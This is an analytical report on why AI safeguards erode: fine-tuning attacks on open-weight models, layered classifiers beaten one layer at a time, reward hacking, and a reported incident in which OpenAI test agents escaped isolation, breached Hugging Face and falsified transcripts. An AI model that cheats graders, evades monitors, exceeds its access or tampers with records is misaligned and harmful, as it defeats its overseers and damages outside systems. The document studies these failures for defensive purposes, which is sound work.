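Designers usually test such defences against an attacker who trains for a fixed time. Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker keeps training. They applied each of six defences to each of four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then retrained the models on 9,000 harmful examples. They did this at three learning rates, which determine how much each training step changes the model, for a total of 72 runs. At 21 points in each run, they measured how useful the model's answers to harmful requests were, on a scale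 from 0 to 1, and how well it did on ordinary test questions.

All 72 models were more harmful at the end of training than at release, by an average of 0.37. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the examples, at about the same stage as for an undefended model. The defences made almost no lasting difference for Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, where the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one reached 0.528.

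Other curves show the need to measure ability as well as harm. With a defence called Vaccine, Llama 2's harmfulness rose from 0.01 before the attack to 0.39 at the highest learning rate, and the model also became better at ordinary questions. With a defence called VAA, Qwen3's harmfulness ended at 0.24, but its score on ordinary questions fell from 46% to 26%. That is close to the score from guessing on four-choice questions, so the model would be much less useful to an attacker.

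One combination, the VAA defence on a model called Zephyr, largely held, with harmfulness never rising above 0.07. But the defence had already reduced Zephyr's score on ordinary questions from 66% to 43% before any attack, a loss few users would accept.

Zloczower and colleagues ran each setting only once and used one set of harmful examples. But their attack was weak, because they adapted it to each defence only by changing how long they trained. An attacker who tailored the training to each defence might do better. The researchers attribute the failures to each defence's assumption that the attacker is limited, for example to small changes or short training. A real attacker can exceed those limits once the model is released.

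Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data before they train the model. Refusal training teaches the model not to use what it knows but leaves the knowledge in place, so an attacker who retrains the model only has to undo the refusal. If the model never learned the material, the attacker must find it and teach it to the model. That requires more expertise, although someone who already has the right documents could supply them to the model.

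AISI says early evidence suggests that leaving harmful material out of the training data can keep a model from learning dangerous skills while preserving useful ones, but it is unclear how precise or effective the method is. It probably suits narrow subjects better than broad ones, because a developer could leave out papers on a few dangerous viruses but could hardly leave out everything that helps with fraud. One of the six defences in Zloczower's study instead removed knowledge after training, using a method adapted from biology to harmful answers in general, and it eroded like the other five.

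AISI cites estimates that open models trail the best hosted ones by four to eight months. If open models gain a dangerous ability without lasting safeguards, fixing a hosted model's safeguards won't keep that ability out of reach for long.

### Do extra layers multiply the protection?

If one safeguard misses 10% of attacks and a second also misses 10%, it is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that only 1% get through both. As with drug combinations, that is right only if the failures are independent. In general, the share that gets past both is

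p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each safeguard misses and ρ is the correlation between their failures. With 10% for each, this becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Correlation between failures (ρ) | Attacks that get past both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

A correlation of only 0.1 nearly doubles the number of attacks that succeed. At a correlation of 1, the second safeguard adds nothing. The formula applies to a fixed set of attacks, but a capable attacker looks for ones that both safeguards miss.

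In *STACK*, a paper for the AAAI artificial intelligence conference, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) protected an open-weight model with one classifier to screen questions and another to screen answers. On a set of especially dangerous requests, three standard attacks never succeeded, but an attack designed to defeat layered safeguards one layer at a time succeeded in 71% of cases. A version they prepared on a substitute system, without access to the real one, succeeded in 33%.

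In the 71% test, the attacker could tell which layer had blocked each request, and so could work on each layer separately. Developers therefore have good reason to hide which layer blocked a request. McKenzie and colleagues had set the classifiers to refuse 15% of harmless requests, far more than most services could tolerate, which should have favoured the defence. But they built their system from fairly small open models, so the 71% is not an estimate for the safeguards on commercial models.

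In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured how seven safeguards failed, separately and together, on Vicuna, a small open-weight model from 2023 with weak refusal training. The strongest safeguard by far was a guard model that classified questions and answers. The table shows what happened when they combined the other six.

| Safeguards on Vicuna | Harmful requests that succeeded |
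|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Best of the six alone | 65% |
| All six, multiplying their separate rates | 14% |
| All six, counting only requests that beat each one separately | 47% |
| All six, attacked together | 57% |

Multiplying the six safeguards' failure rates gives a badly wrong answer because all six protect the same model. Some harmful requests easily get past that model's own refusals, and these tend to succeed whichever safeguard is present. Differences in difficulty between requests accounted for about 71% of the correlation between the safeguards' failures. Counting only the requests that beat all six safeguards when each was used alone allows for much of this, but the resulting estimate was still too optimistic.

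Alotaibi and Ahmed also looked for pairs of safeguards that shared weaknesses not explained by the underlying model. Running the same attack twice on the unguarded model succeeded on many of the same requests each time, and they found no pair whose shared failures they could distinguish from this effect. Their results therefore don't show that the safeguards had a common design flaw, but they do show that safeguards can fail on the same requests without one. Developers can't assume that two safeguards fail independently just because they work differently.

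Combining the layers helped somewhat, since 57% is better than the 65% for the best of the six. However, none of the four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested did better than its stronger member. The guard model alone reduced the success rate to 3%, and adding the other six layers brought it to 2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A different attack with a thirtieth of the search budget got 19% of requests past the guard model. Nearly all of the seven-layer system's protection therefore depended on one layer, whose strength varied with the attack.

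Combining the safeguards increased false refusals faster than it increased protection. Without safeguards, Vicuna failed to answer 8 of 100 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones. When each safeguard was used alone, 60 of the requests were refused by at least one of them, but the complete system refused 83. Some safeguards changed how the model responded, which led to refusals that no safeguard caused alone. On a separate set of 400 harmless requests, the complete system refused 398.

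These safeguards were much cruder than those on leading hosted models, and most barely affected the attacks. Anthropic's probe and classifier may complement each other better. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's and classifier's mistakes were less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers, and that the two together stopped more attacks than either alone. But they measured this on stored attacks, and used the same test data to choose how to weight the two scores.

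Alotaibi and Ahmed give a reason for caution about stored attacks. One of their probes was good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and blocked 89% of plainly worded harmful requests to Vicuna, but it blocked none of the prompts that the attacker had worked on. The stronger evidence for Anthropic's combination is the bounty, in which people attacked the complete system and found one serious bypass in about 198,000 attempts.

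## What changes when the AI system itself is what adapts?

The people who attacked Anthropic's classifiers were trying to get past them. A safeguard can also lose its effect when nobody is trying to beat it, because training can favour behaviour that the safeguard misses.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task many times. A grader, usually a program or another model, scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If an attempt scores well because the model cheated in a way the grader missed, training reinforces the cheating just as it would reinforce honest work. Researchers call this reward hacking, and like the spread of penicillin resistance, it requires no intent.

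Suppose honest work on some difficult tasks earns an average score of 0.2, while undetected cheating earns 1. At first the model works honestly in 90% of attempts, cheats crudely in 9% and cheats subtly in 1%. The developer adds a check that gives crude cheating a score of 0 but misses subtle cheating. In a simplified picture of training, each round changes the share of each behaviour like this:

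new share = old share × its score / average score

| | Cheating the check detects | Actual cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9% | 10% |
| After round 1 | 0% | 5% |
| After round 2 | 0% | 22% |
| After round 3 | 0% | 58% |
| After round 4 | 0% | 87% |

The check halves cheating after one round, so a developer who stopped measuring then would call it effective. But subtle cheating scores five times as much as honest work, so the ratio of subtle cheating to honest work grows fivefold every round. By the fourth round, subtle cheating dominates and the check still detects nothing.

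The result depends on two features of the example. If the model never cheated subtly before training, there would be no subtle cheating to reinforce, and the check would work. If honest work also earned a reward of 1, subtle cheating would stay at about 1%. The pressure to cheat is therefore greatest on tasks that honest work rarely solves.

Models sometimes cheat in this way even when they understand the task. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, caught models cheating on its tests and concluded from their written reasoning that the models knew users did not want this.

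### Close substitutes and growing ability

Developers who notice a bad behaviour can penalise it. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, warns that if a system ranks action X highest and its developers add a penalty meant to exclude X, the system may then choose the most similar action that the penalty misses.

Yudkowsky's example starts from early proposals to build an AI that produces human happiness. Suppose such an AI gives people a euphoric drug. If the developers penalise that drug, the AI switches to another. If they then penalise every known drug, the AI designs a new one once it is capable enough.

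This is displacement, and it depends on similar conditions. The system must still favour the same result after the penalty, a close substitute must exist, and the system must be able to find it. The first condition is the most doubtful for a trained model. Training on one penalty might make the model less inclined to drug people at all, and so less inclined to use substitutes. Or it might only teach the model to avoid the drugs on the list. A developer can't tell from the argument alone which will happen.

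Scott Garrabrant's idea of robustness to scale concerns a system's abilities more than its goals. Conjecture's *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022) summarises his three requirements for an AI safety method. The method should keep working as the AI gets better, keep working if the AI is imperfect, and not rely on different parts of the system being equally capable.

The last requirement matters when, for example, one model proposes plans and another checks them for flaws. If the developers improve only the first model, it may produce plans whose flaws the second cannot detect. AISI described a similar weakness where models can use a language their monitor cannot process.

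A developer can test the first requirement by imagining that the system fully maximised its target. In the cheating example, a model with the highest possible score would always cheat subtly, so the check fails this test even though it looked good after one round of training.

The test may be too strict for a system that will never come close to that maximum. A developer might also measure both models and stop improving the planner before it outgrows the checker, which is reasonable if the measurements are reliable and someone repeats them after every upgrade. Garrabrant allowed that developers might accept a system that fails his requirements, as long as they do so knowingly.

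### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, but it intended to keep the agents off the internet and separate from one another. The agents got past these restrictions and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report trace the behaviour back to May.

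| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An internal team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run, which they decide need not stop |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI revokes the agents' access and blocks the openings it knows about |
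| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and regain access to the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices unusual activity and connects it to the attack |

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on one internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

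Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the required answers anyway, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to get around.

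### Adaptation, a gap or greater ability?

OpenAI's review of past training gives the best evidence of adaptation. In one case, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and received a positive score. OpenAI also found that agents increasingly probed beyond their permitted environment during one of the training runs behind the internal model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant in that run, but the rate of more serious forms rose sharply.

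This closely resembles the cheating example, because training rewarded what the grader failed to catch. But it shows the model adapting to the scoring, not to the controls that OpenAI introduced in July. OpenAI says only that the reinforced behaviour may have contributed to what the model did in the tests.

The events of 5 to 8 July look more like a response to a control. OpenAI blocked one way for the agents to communicate, and a day after testing resumed they had found another. The agents that found it came from a model that had trained while the first message board existed. Tests do not normally change a model's parameters, so the agents probably found the new route by searching during the test, using habits they had learned earlier.

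That fits Yudkowsky's prediction of a close substitute. But agents that had never met the July controls might have found the same route, so the timing doesn't prove that the controls caused the change. It does show that closing the first route left the agents with as much reason as before to look for another. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

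The evidence for a gap is stronger. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. However, it had improved its monitors for the investigation using what it knew about the incident, so this may be a static test against a familiar attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that the company had also missed or failed to act on several earlier signs.

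Greater ability clearly mattered too, since the agents combined software flaws that nobody had known about. But the internal model was similar in size to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that training may explain its behaviour better than its size does. The model's 95% share of the agents in the attack doesn't show whether this is true, because that share depends on how many copies of each model OpenAI was running.

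The agents' behaviour also varied more than it would have if they had all been pursuing a fixed goal. Of 533 agents already active on the message board, over 90% quickly joined the attack, but some refused because they considered it unethical. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software from one of its public products could reduce the model's tendency to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of its earlier level. A general instruction to stay within bounds can apparently discourage many routes at once, at least before training rewards the model for ignoring it.

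The record therefore shows that important safeguards were missing and that agents replaced a blocked route within days. Training plausibly made such behaviour more likely, but that claim rests on OpenAI's own analysis. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose in training and whether the safeguards and planned fixes were effective. METR also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to investigate how training and deployment produce such motives, ideally with independent researchers.

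### The controls that followed

By late August, OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning and begun to isolate its test environments more strictly. It now required monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in training or tests. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

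OpenAI also expanded its use of graders that reward a model for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. This addresses the model's incentive to look for another way to cheat. On an impossible task, honest work scores 0. If cheating succeeds one time in ten, it scores 0.1 on average, so training favours cheating over giving up. If reporting the problem scored 0.3, training would favour reporting instead. But the new reward needs its own check, because a model could learn to report difficult tasks as broken.

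OpenAI was still putting some of these controls in place in late August. An agent might later get past a network restriction. That would show adaptation to the new controls only if the restriction was one of them, had been working, and failed because agents changed their behaviour. If it was an older restriction that OpenAI had not yet strengthened, it would be another example of a gap.

### Keeping a check out of training

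In the cheating example, the check lost its value as a measurement because its result affected the score. This is Goodhart's observation about targets, except that the adaptation comes from training rather than from banks and their customers.

Suppose the same check had only reported cheating to the developer, without changing any scores. Crude and subtle cheating would have earned the same reward, so the check would have continued to catch 90% of all cheating. After the first round it would have detected cheating in 32% of attempts, enough for any developer to stop the run. But reporting alone would not have reduced cheating, which would have reached 99% by the fourth round if nobody had acted on the reports.

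OpenAI says it keeps automated graders from seeing a model's written reasoning during reinforcement learning. METR says the company tries to avoid training on this reasoning. If a grader penalised a model for writing that it was about to cheat, training could reduce the cheating, or it could favour models that cheated without writing about it. Graders that see only actions and results don't directly penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, so the reasoning is more likely to remain useful to monitors.

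The July attack weakly supports this. At least 20% of the agents that METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, because they expected the scoring program to read it. They showed no such interest in disguising their reasoning. METR suggests that OpenAI's training practice may explain the difference, but the agents could also have formed their expectations by reading about the test.

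Some of the tampering succeeded. METR found falsified actions or results in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave it, all of them small experiments. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, but the difference matters to anyone who relies on transcripts as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

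Developers can still select for models that evade a monitor even if they keep it away from the graders. Suppose every training run produces a model that cheats, and the monitor misses the cheating in one run out of ten. A developer who restarts training until the monitor finds nothing will need ten runs on average and will end up with a model that cheats. This selection pressure is much weaker than the pressure within a training run because it involves far fewer selection steps. It is still a reason to look for the cause of an alarm before restarting.

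A check can also mislead if the model recognises it, as Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two models to avoid covert rule-breaking. The models then broke fewer rules in artificial test scenarios, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested, and believing this made them behave better.

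## When is a countermeasure that will be defeated still worth using?

A monitor can catch a lot of cheating before models learn to evade it. A countermeasure with a short life may therefore prevent enough harm to justify its cost. Its value is

Value = h × s × T + D − C − G

Here h is the harm the opponent would do each month without the measure, s is the share of that harm the measure stops, and T is the number of months the measure works. D is the value of whatever the delay makes possible. C is the cost of the measure plus its burden on innocent people, such as a biologist whose questions a classifier refuses. G is any lasting gain the opponent makes by learning to beat the measure, such as the new skills that RAND feared terrorist groups would acquire.

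In the formula, the measure has no value after T months. That estimate is often too low, since drugs and vaccines kept improving health after resistance appeared.

### Replacing measures as they fail

Suppose an opponent does 10 units of harm a month. A short-lived measure stops 90% of it for 4 months, while a lasting one stops 40% for 36 months.

| | Harm prevented per month | Months | Total prevented |
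|---|---|---|---|
| One short-lived measure | 9 | 4 | 36 |
| The lasting measure | 4 | 36 | 144 |
| Nine short-lived measures in succession | 9 | 36 | 324 |

Nine short-lived measures prevent 180 units more than the lasting one. If the lasting measure is free, the nine are the better choice only when they cost less than 180 in total, or 20 each. A short-lived measure that costs 30 would be worth buying if there were no alternative, because it prevents 36, but nine of them would be a worse choice than the lasting measure.

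The calculation also assumes that an equally good replacement is ready the moment each measure fails.

| What goes wrong | Harm that renewal prevents over 36 months |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 324 |
| A two-month gap after each measure | 216 |
| A five-month gap after each measure | 144 |
| Only four measures exist | 144 |
| Each measure lasts three quarters as long as the one before | Less than 144 |

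With two-month gaps between measures, only six fit into 36 months, and each must cost less than 12 units for renewal to beat a lasting measure that costs nothing. With five-month gaps, renewal has no advantage even if its measures are free.

New measures can also run out. Seed companies kept reusing earlier Bt proteins in their combinations against rootworm. The opponent may also get faster at defeating each new measure, as the British did with the German radio beams. In the last row of the table, even an endless supply of new measures would prevent at most 144 units.

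A single disastrous failure can outweigh all the harm that renewal prevents. If each defeat carries a 2% chance of a catastrophe that does 1,000 units of harm, the expected loss is 20 units per defeat, which cancels renewal's advantage over the lasting measure. The lasting measure isn't necessarily safer, though, because it always lets through 60% of the harm, and an attack that gets through could also be catastrophic.

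### Adaptation buffers

Sometimes a measure is valuable mainly because of what people can do during the delay it creates. Britain improved its own radar while it held back Window. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that society can make similar use of a delay in the spread of dangerous AI abilities.

When a model first gains such an ability, for example helping a novice to attack a power grid, only one or two companies have it. Others reach the same level later. Toner calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", because defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. They could train power grid operators, build new security tools, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment. Developers can lengthen the buffer by testing early for dangerous abilities and delaying the open release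 of models that have them.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had already urged governments to work on reducing the harm an AI ability does once it has spread. Toner adds that governments shouldn't rely on stopping the spread, because the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. This is also why compute thresholds go out of date. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models within a year. Nuclear controls work partly because a bomb needs a lot of enriched uranium. If the amount needed kept shrinking, inspectors would have to watch a growing number of people and would have less success.

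Defenders may still need longer to prepare than the buffer lasts. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot, as a critic of open release points out in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Toner accepts this objection and adds that a new technique could make models already in circulation much better at hacking without giving defenders any warning.

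If no preparation would be enough, as might be true of some engineered viruses, there is a case for restricting access for as long as possible. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Toner supports delaying open releases, and she says many people who call for nonproliferation want a delay of only a year or two.

Restrictions can also keep the technology from people who need it for defence. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models, argued that open-source programmers and small security teams should have advanced tools too, according to a Reuters report by Baptista and Chen. The argument suits Z.ai's business, but a volunteer who maintains widely used software does need to find its flaws before attackers do.

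Restricting a model delays attackers less if they can manage without it. Researchers could already find many of the same software flaws by other means, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Limits on release also don't cover what a developer does with its own model, as Lawfare points out. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests.

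### How far behind are open-weight models?

The length of the buffer depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up with hosted ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months. For each day, its researchers found the last date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. They counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of statistical resamples, a generous standard. When they required it to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months.

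Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. Companies also don't always release their best models, and Epoch can't score a model that too few people have tested.

Epoch's May figure covers general ability. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured only hacking and found a lag of four to seven months for two models. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier.

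AISI also ran the models on a simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking, so V4-Pro's lag behind the best closed models could be more than seven months.

Other estimates are similar. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on hacking, and The Decoder reports Lyptus Research's estimate of 5.7 months. AISI believes the gap is closing, because it measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. But in October 2026 Epoch AI put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking, so the trend is unclear.

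Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview provides a real buffer to compare with these estimates. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general sale, giving access only to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. The buffer between Anthropic's announcement and the planned release of those weights was nearly five months.

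That assumes the two models are equally capable. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that, in Anthropic's tests on flaws in part of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. One benchmark can't show that they are equal in general, and Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3.

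Open models also trail closed models that anyone can buy, so withholding Mythos Preview probably did not cause most of this lag. The restriction mainly kept attackers from using Mythos Preview while Z.ai caught up.

### The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, its first model to get that rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one assessment, Astra built an attack that escaped from a browser and ran commands on the computer.

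OpenAI decided to release Astra widely but to limit its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Members of Daybreak Blue, its programme for security professionals, would get access later. The company expected the safeguards to obstruct some legitimate work at first. It also had a commercial reason to attract defenders, because it regards sales to them as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026).

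The restriction is imperfect. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but an attacker can try many times. OpenAI also uses classifiers and watches accounts for misuse. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, an open-weight model with Astra's abilities would arrive between January and April 2027.

By November there was evidence that defenders were using the time. OpenAI's researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that the company trained for security work, to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has fixed many of them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

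Outside defenders have also found flaws. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the EU's cyber agency, ENISA, found four in software that EU institutions use, and that all four now have published fixes. Poland's national response team found six in a widely used router system, and the manufacturer fixed them. These defenders used various OpenAI models, so the results don't show how much Astra's extra ability contributed.

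OpenAI's effort looks small beside the task. Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, reports that OpenAI counts only "thousands" of professionals in Daybreak. OpenAI spent $1.2 million searching for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, compared with about $6 million on a problem in fluid dynamics. One Daybreak member, Max Justicz, used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a severe flaw affecting Ubuntu servers in two hours, but he says OpenAI has since made Daybreak Blue less useful for such work. OpenAI has also announced a $1 billion initiative for defenders of critical infrastructure.

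The number of flaws defenders find doesn't show how much safer people are. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Project Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 flaws, but nobody knows how many remain. Suppose defenders find 60% of the flaws that attackers would use, developers fix 80% of those in time, and 70% of users install the fixes. Together, these steps would remove about a third of the attackers' opportunities (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34).

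### When delay achieves little

Suppose a new ability lets attackers do 10 units of harm a month until defenders fix the weaknesses it exposes, which takes six months of work. A restriction keeps the ability from attackers for four months.

| | Defenders start work | Defenders finish | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Now | Month 6 | 60 |
| Restriction, defenders start at once | Now | Month 6 | 20 |
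| Restriction, defenders wait for the first attacks | Month 4 | Month 10 | 60 |
| Restriction, defenders react two months late | Month 6 | Month 12 | 80 |

Defenders who start at once cut the harm by two thirds. If they wait for the first attacks, the restriction only postpones the harm. In the last row, people trust the restriction so much that they neglect better protection, and they end up worse off than if there had been no restriction. Something similar may have happened in OpenAI's July tests, where the company relied on isolating its agents and did not run the monitors it already had.

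A delay can also be too short for anyone to use. Z.ai spent its two weeks testing GLM-5.3's safeguards with selected partners. Two weeks is barely enough time to install fixes that already exist. An organisation that manages many Windows computers typically needs seven days to send an update to 90% of them and forces them to restart only on day 11, according to SecurityWeek.

Slow installation of security fixes became more dangerous once GLM-5.3 was available, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw is. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes experiments in which the model built working attacks on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, after more than $100,000 of preparation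 and testing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Similar attempts on Chrome failed, although the researchers spent about $100,000. The researchers recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to release them. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, which may still be too slow against attacks that take less than two days to build.

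## How should a proposed safeguard be tested before anyone relies on it?

Nobody can work out whether a short-lived safeguard is worth its cost without some idea of how long it will last and what it will take to beat. A static test gives neither figure, and the defender usually has to commit money before any real opponent has tried. A defender can still get a rough estimate beforehand by working through seven steps in order:

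1. Name the opponent and its resources.
2. List the ways it could respond.
3. State what it must learn to defeat the safeguard.
4. Test with people who know the design and can revise their attempts.
5. Report success as a function of effort, not as one rate.
6. Estimate the cost of repair.
7. Decide in advance which result would end reliance on the safeguard.

Much of this section follows RAND's advice to US officials who plan defences against terrorism. The example is a company that wants to screen a hosted model with a classifier that blocks help with biological weapons.

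### The opponent and its options

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical company could evaluate its safeguards against misuse. The opponent in the example is a novice acting alone, with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

That choice limits what the test can show. A trained biologist might need help with only a few questions, so a safeguard that wears out a novice over hundreds of questions could do little to stop the biologist. A company that also worries about trained biologists needs a separate test.

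The four kinds of response that RAND found among terrorist groups are a starting list of what the novice might try. For example, he could change his working practices by spreading his questions over several accounts, so that each looks harmless. He could change his technology by using software to search for a wording that gets past the classifier. He could also go elsewhere and ask an open-weight model, which the classifier can't prevent.

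An attacker could also overload the screening. The Provisional IRA worked out how many emergency teams the government had and then planted enough bombs and hoaxes to exceed that number. A classifier that passes doubtful cases to human reviewers has a similar weakness, because anyone can flood the reviewers with harmless questions that look suspicious.

RAND then advises planners to ask what the opponent would need to find out. The opponent might learn a secret through a leak or by probing, and some groups will sacrifice low-level members to test a defence. An attacker can test a classifier with a throwaway account and lose almost nothing. The company should therefore hide which check a question failed, but still assume that the attacker knows the design.

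### Testers who know the design

RAND recommends testing a new technology against known countermoves before anyone builds it. It would also test databases and other systems that the opponent never touches directly. For example, the IRA didn't need access to the police's telephone tip lines to abuse them. It used them to implicate innocent people and lure security forces into traps.

Testing a safeguard against known countermoves is only a minimum, since defences that stopped nearly every published attack on language models failed against attackers who revised their attempts. Clymer and colleagues therefore have experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the whole project, then let testers try to get them answered in any order and with any wording. The testers have at least the resources and information that a novice would have. The company pays them large sums for success and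 chooses people who own no shares in it.

The company also avoids training its safeguards on the testers' attempts, except through the repair process it would use for any customer. Otherwise the safeguards might become good at stopping only these testers.

A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unguarded model would give). Each tester's scores give a curve showing how many requests the tester has got answered after a given number of hours.

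Account bans get a separate test, because constant bans would leave the testers little time to search. In the main test, the company tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their totals instead of banning them. Another team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust that time for illegal methods the team couldn't use.

### Three measurements that can disagree

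Suppose the company has to choose between two classifiers, P and Q. The figures in the table are invented.

| | Classifier P | Classifier Q |
|---|---|---|
| Stored attacks that succeed | 0.5% | 4% |
| Expert hours to find a universal jailbreak | 3 | 40 |
| Days a jailbreak works before repair | 2 | 30 |
| Expert hours for one afternoon's access | 3 | 40 |
| Expert hours for 60 days' access | 90 | 80 |

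The static test favours P, but only against somebody who copies a known attack.

If one afternoon with the model is enough to do harm, an attacker needs far more expert hours to get past Q than P, because a jailbreak takes 40 hours against Q and three against P. For a project that takes 60 days, the totals are close, because jailbreaks against P are repaired sooner and the attacker has to find more of them. The attacker needs 30 jailbreaks against P, which take 90 hours, and two against Q, which take 80.

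The 90-hour figure for P holds only if the company notices all 30 jailbreaks and the attacker starts afresh each time. If the attacker keeps quiet and the company notices nothing, three hours' work gets him past P for as long as he likes, while Q still takes 40 hours. On these figures, Q is the better choice unless the company can show that it would detect nearly every jailbreak, and even then P is only slightly ahead.

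The expert-hours figures for the two classifiers don't apply to a novice who gets a jailbreak from someone else. The hypothetical company in Clymer's example pays for reports of jailbreaks and also buys jailbreaks on black markets when a novice might pay the price.

### The cost of failure and repair

RAND wants planners to count the risk of defeat when they compare costs and benefits, as a business counts the risk that a competitor will bring out a better product. Suppose a safeguard costs 100 and should prevent harm worth 40 a year for five years, or 200 in all. If opponents have a 40% chance of defeating it by the end of each year, it will work for 2.3 years on average and prevent harm worth 92, less than it cost.

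The size of this discount should depend on several features of the safeguard. RAND asks whether the opponent could beat it with a simple change of practice, whether one trick would cancel all of its benefit, whether the opponent must make an effort once or every time, and whether the defender can alter it. The classifier's strength is that the company can retrain it, but a universal jailbreak cancels nearly all of its benefit.

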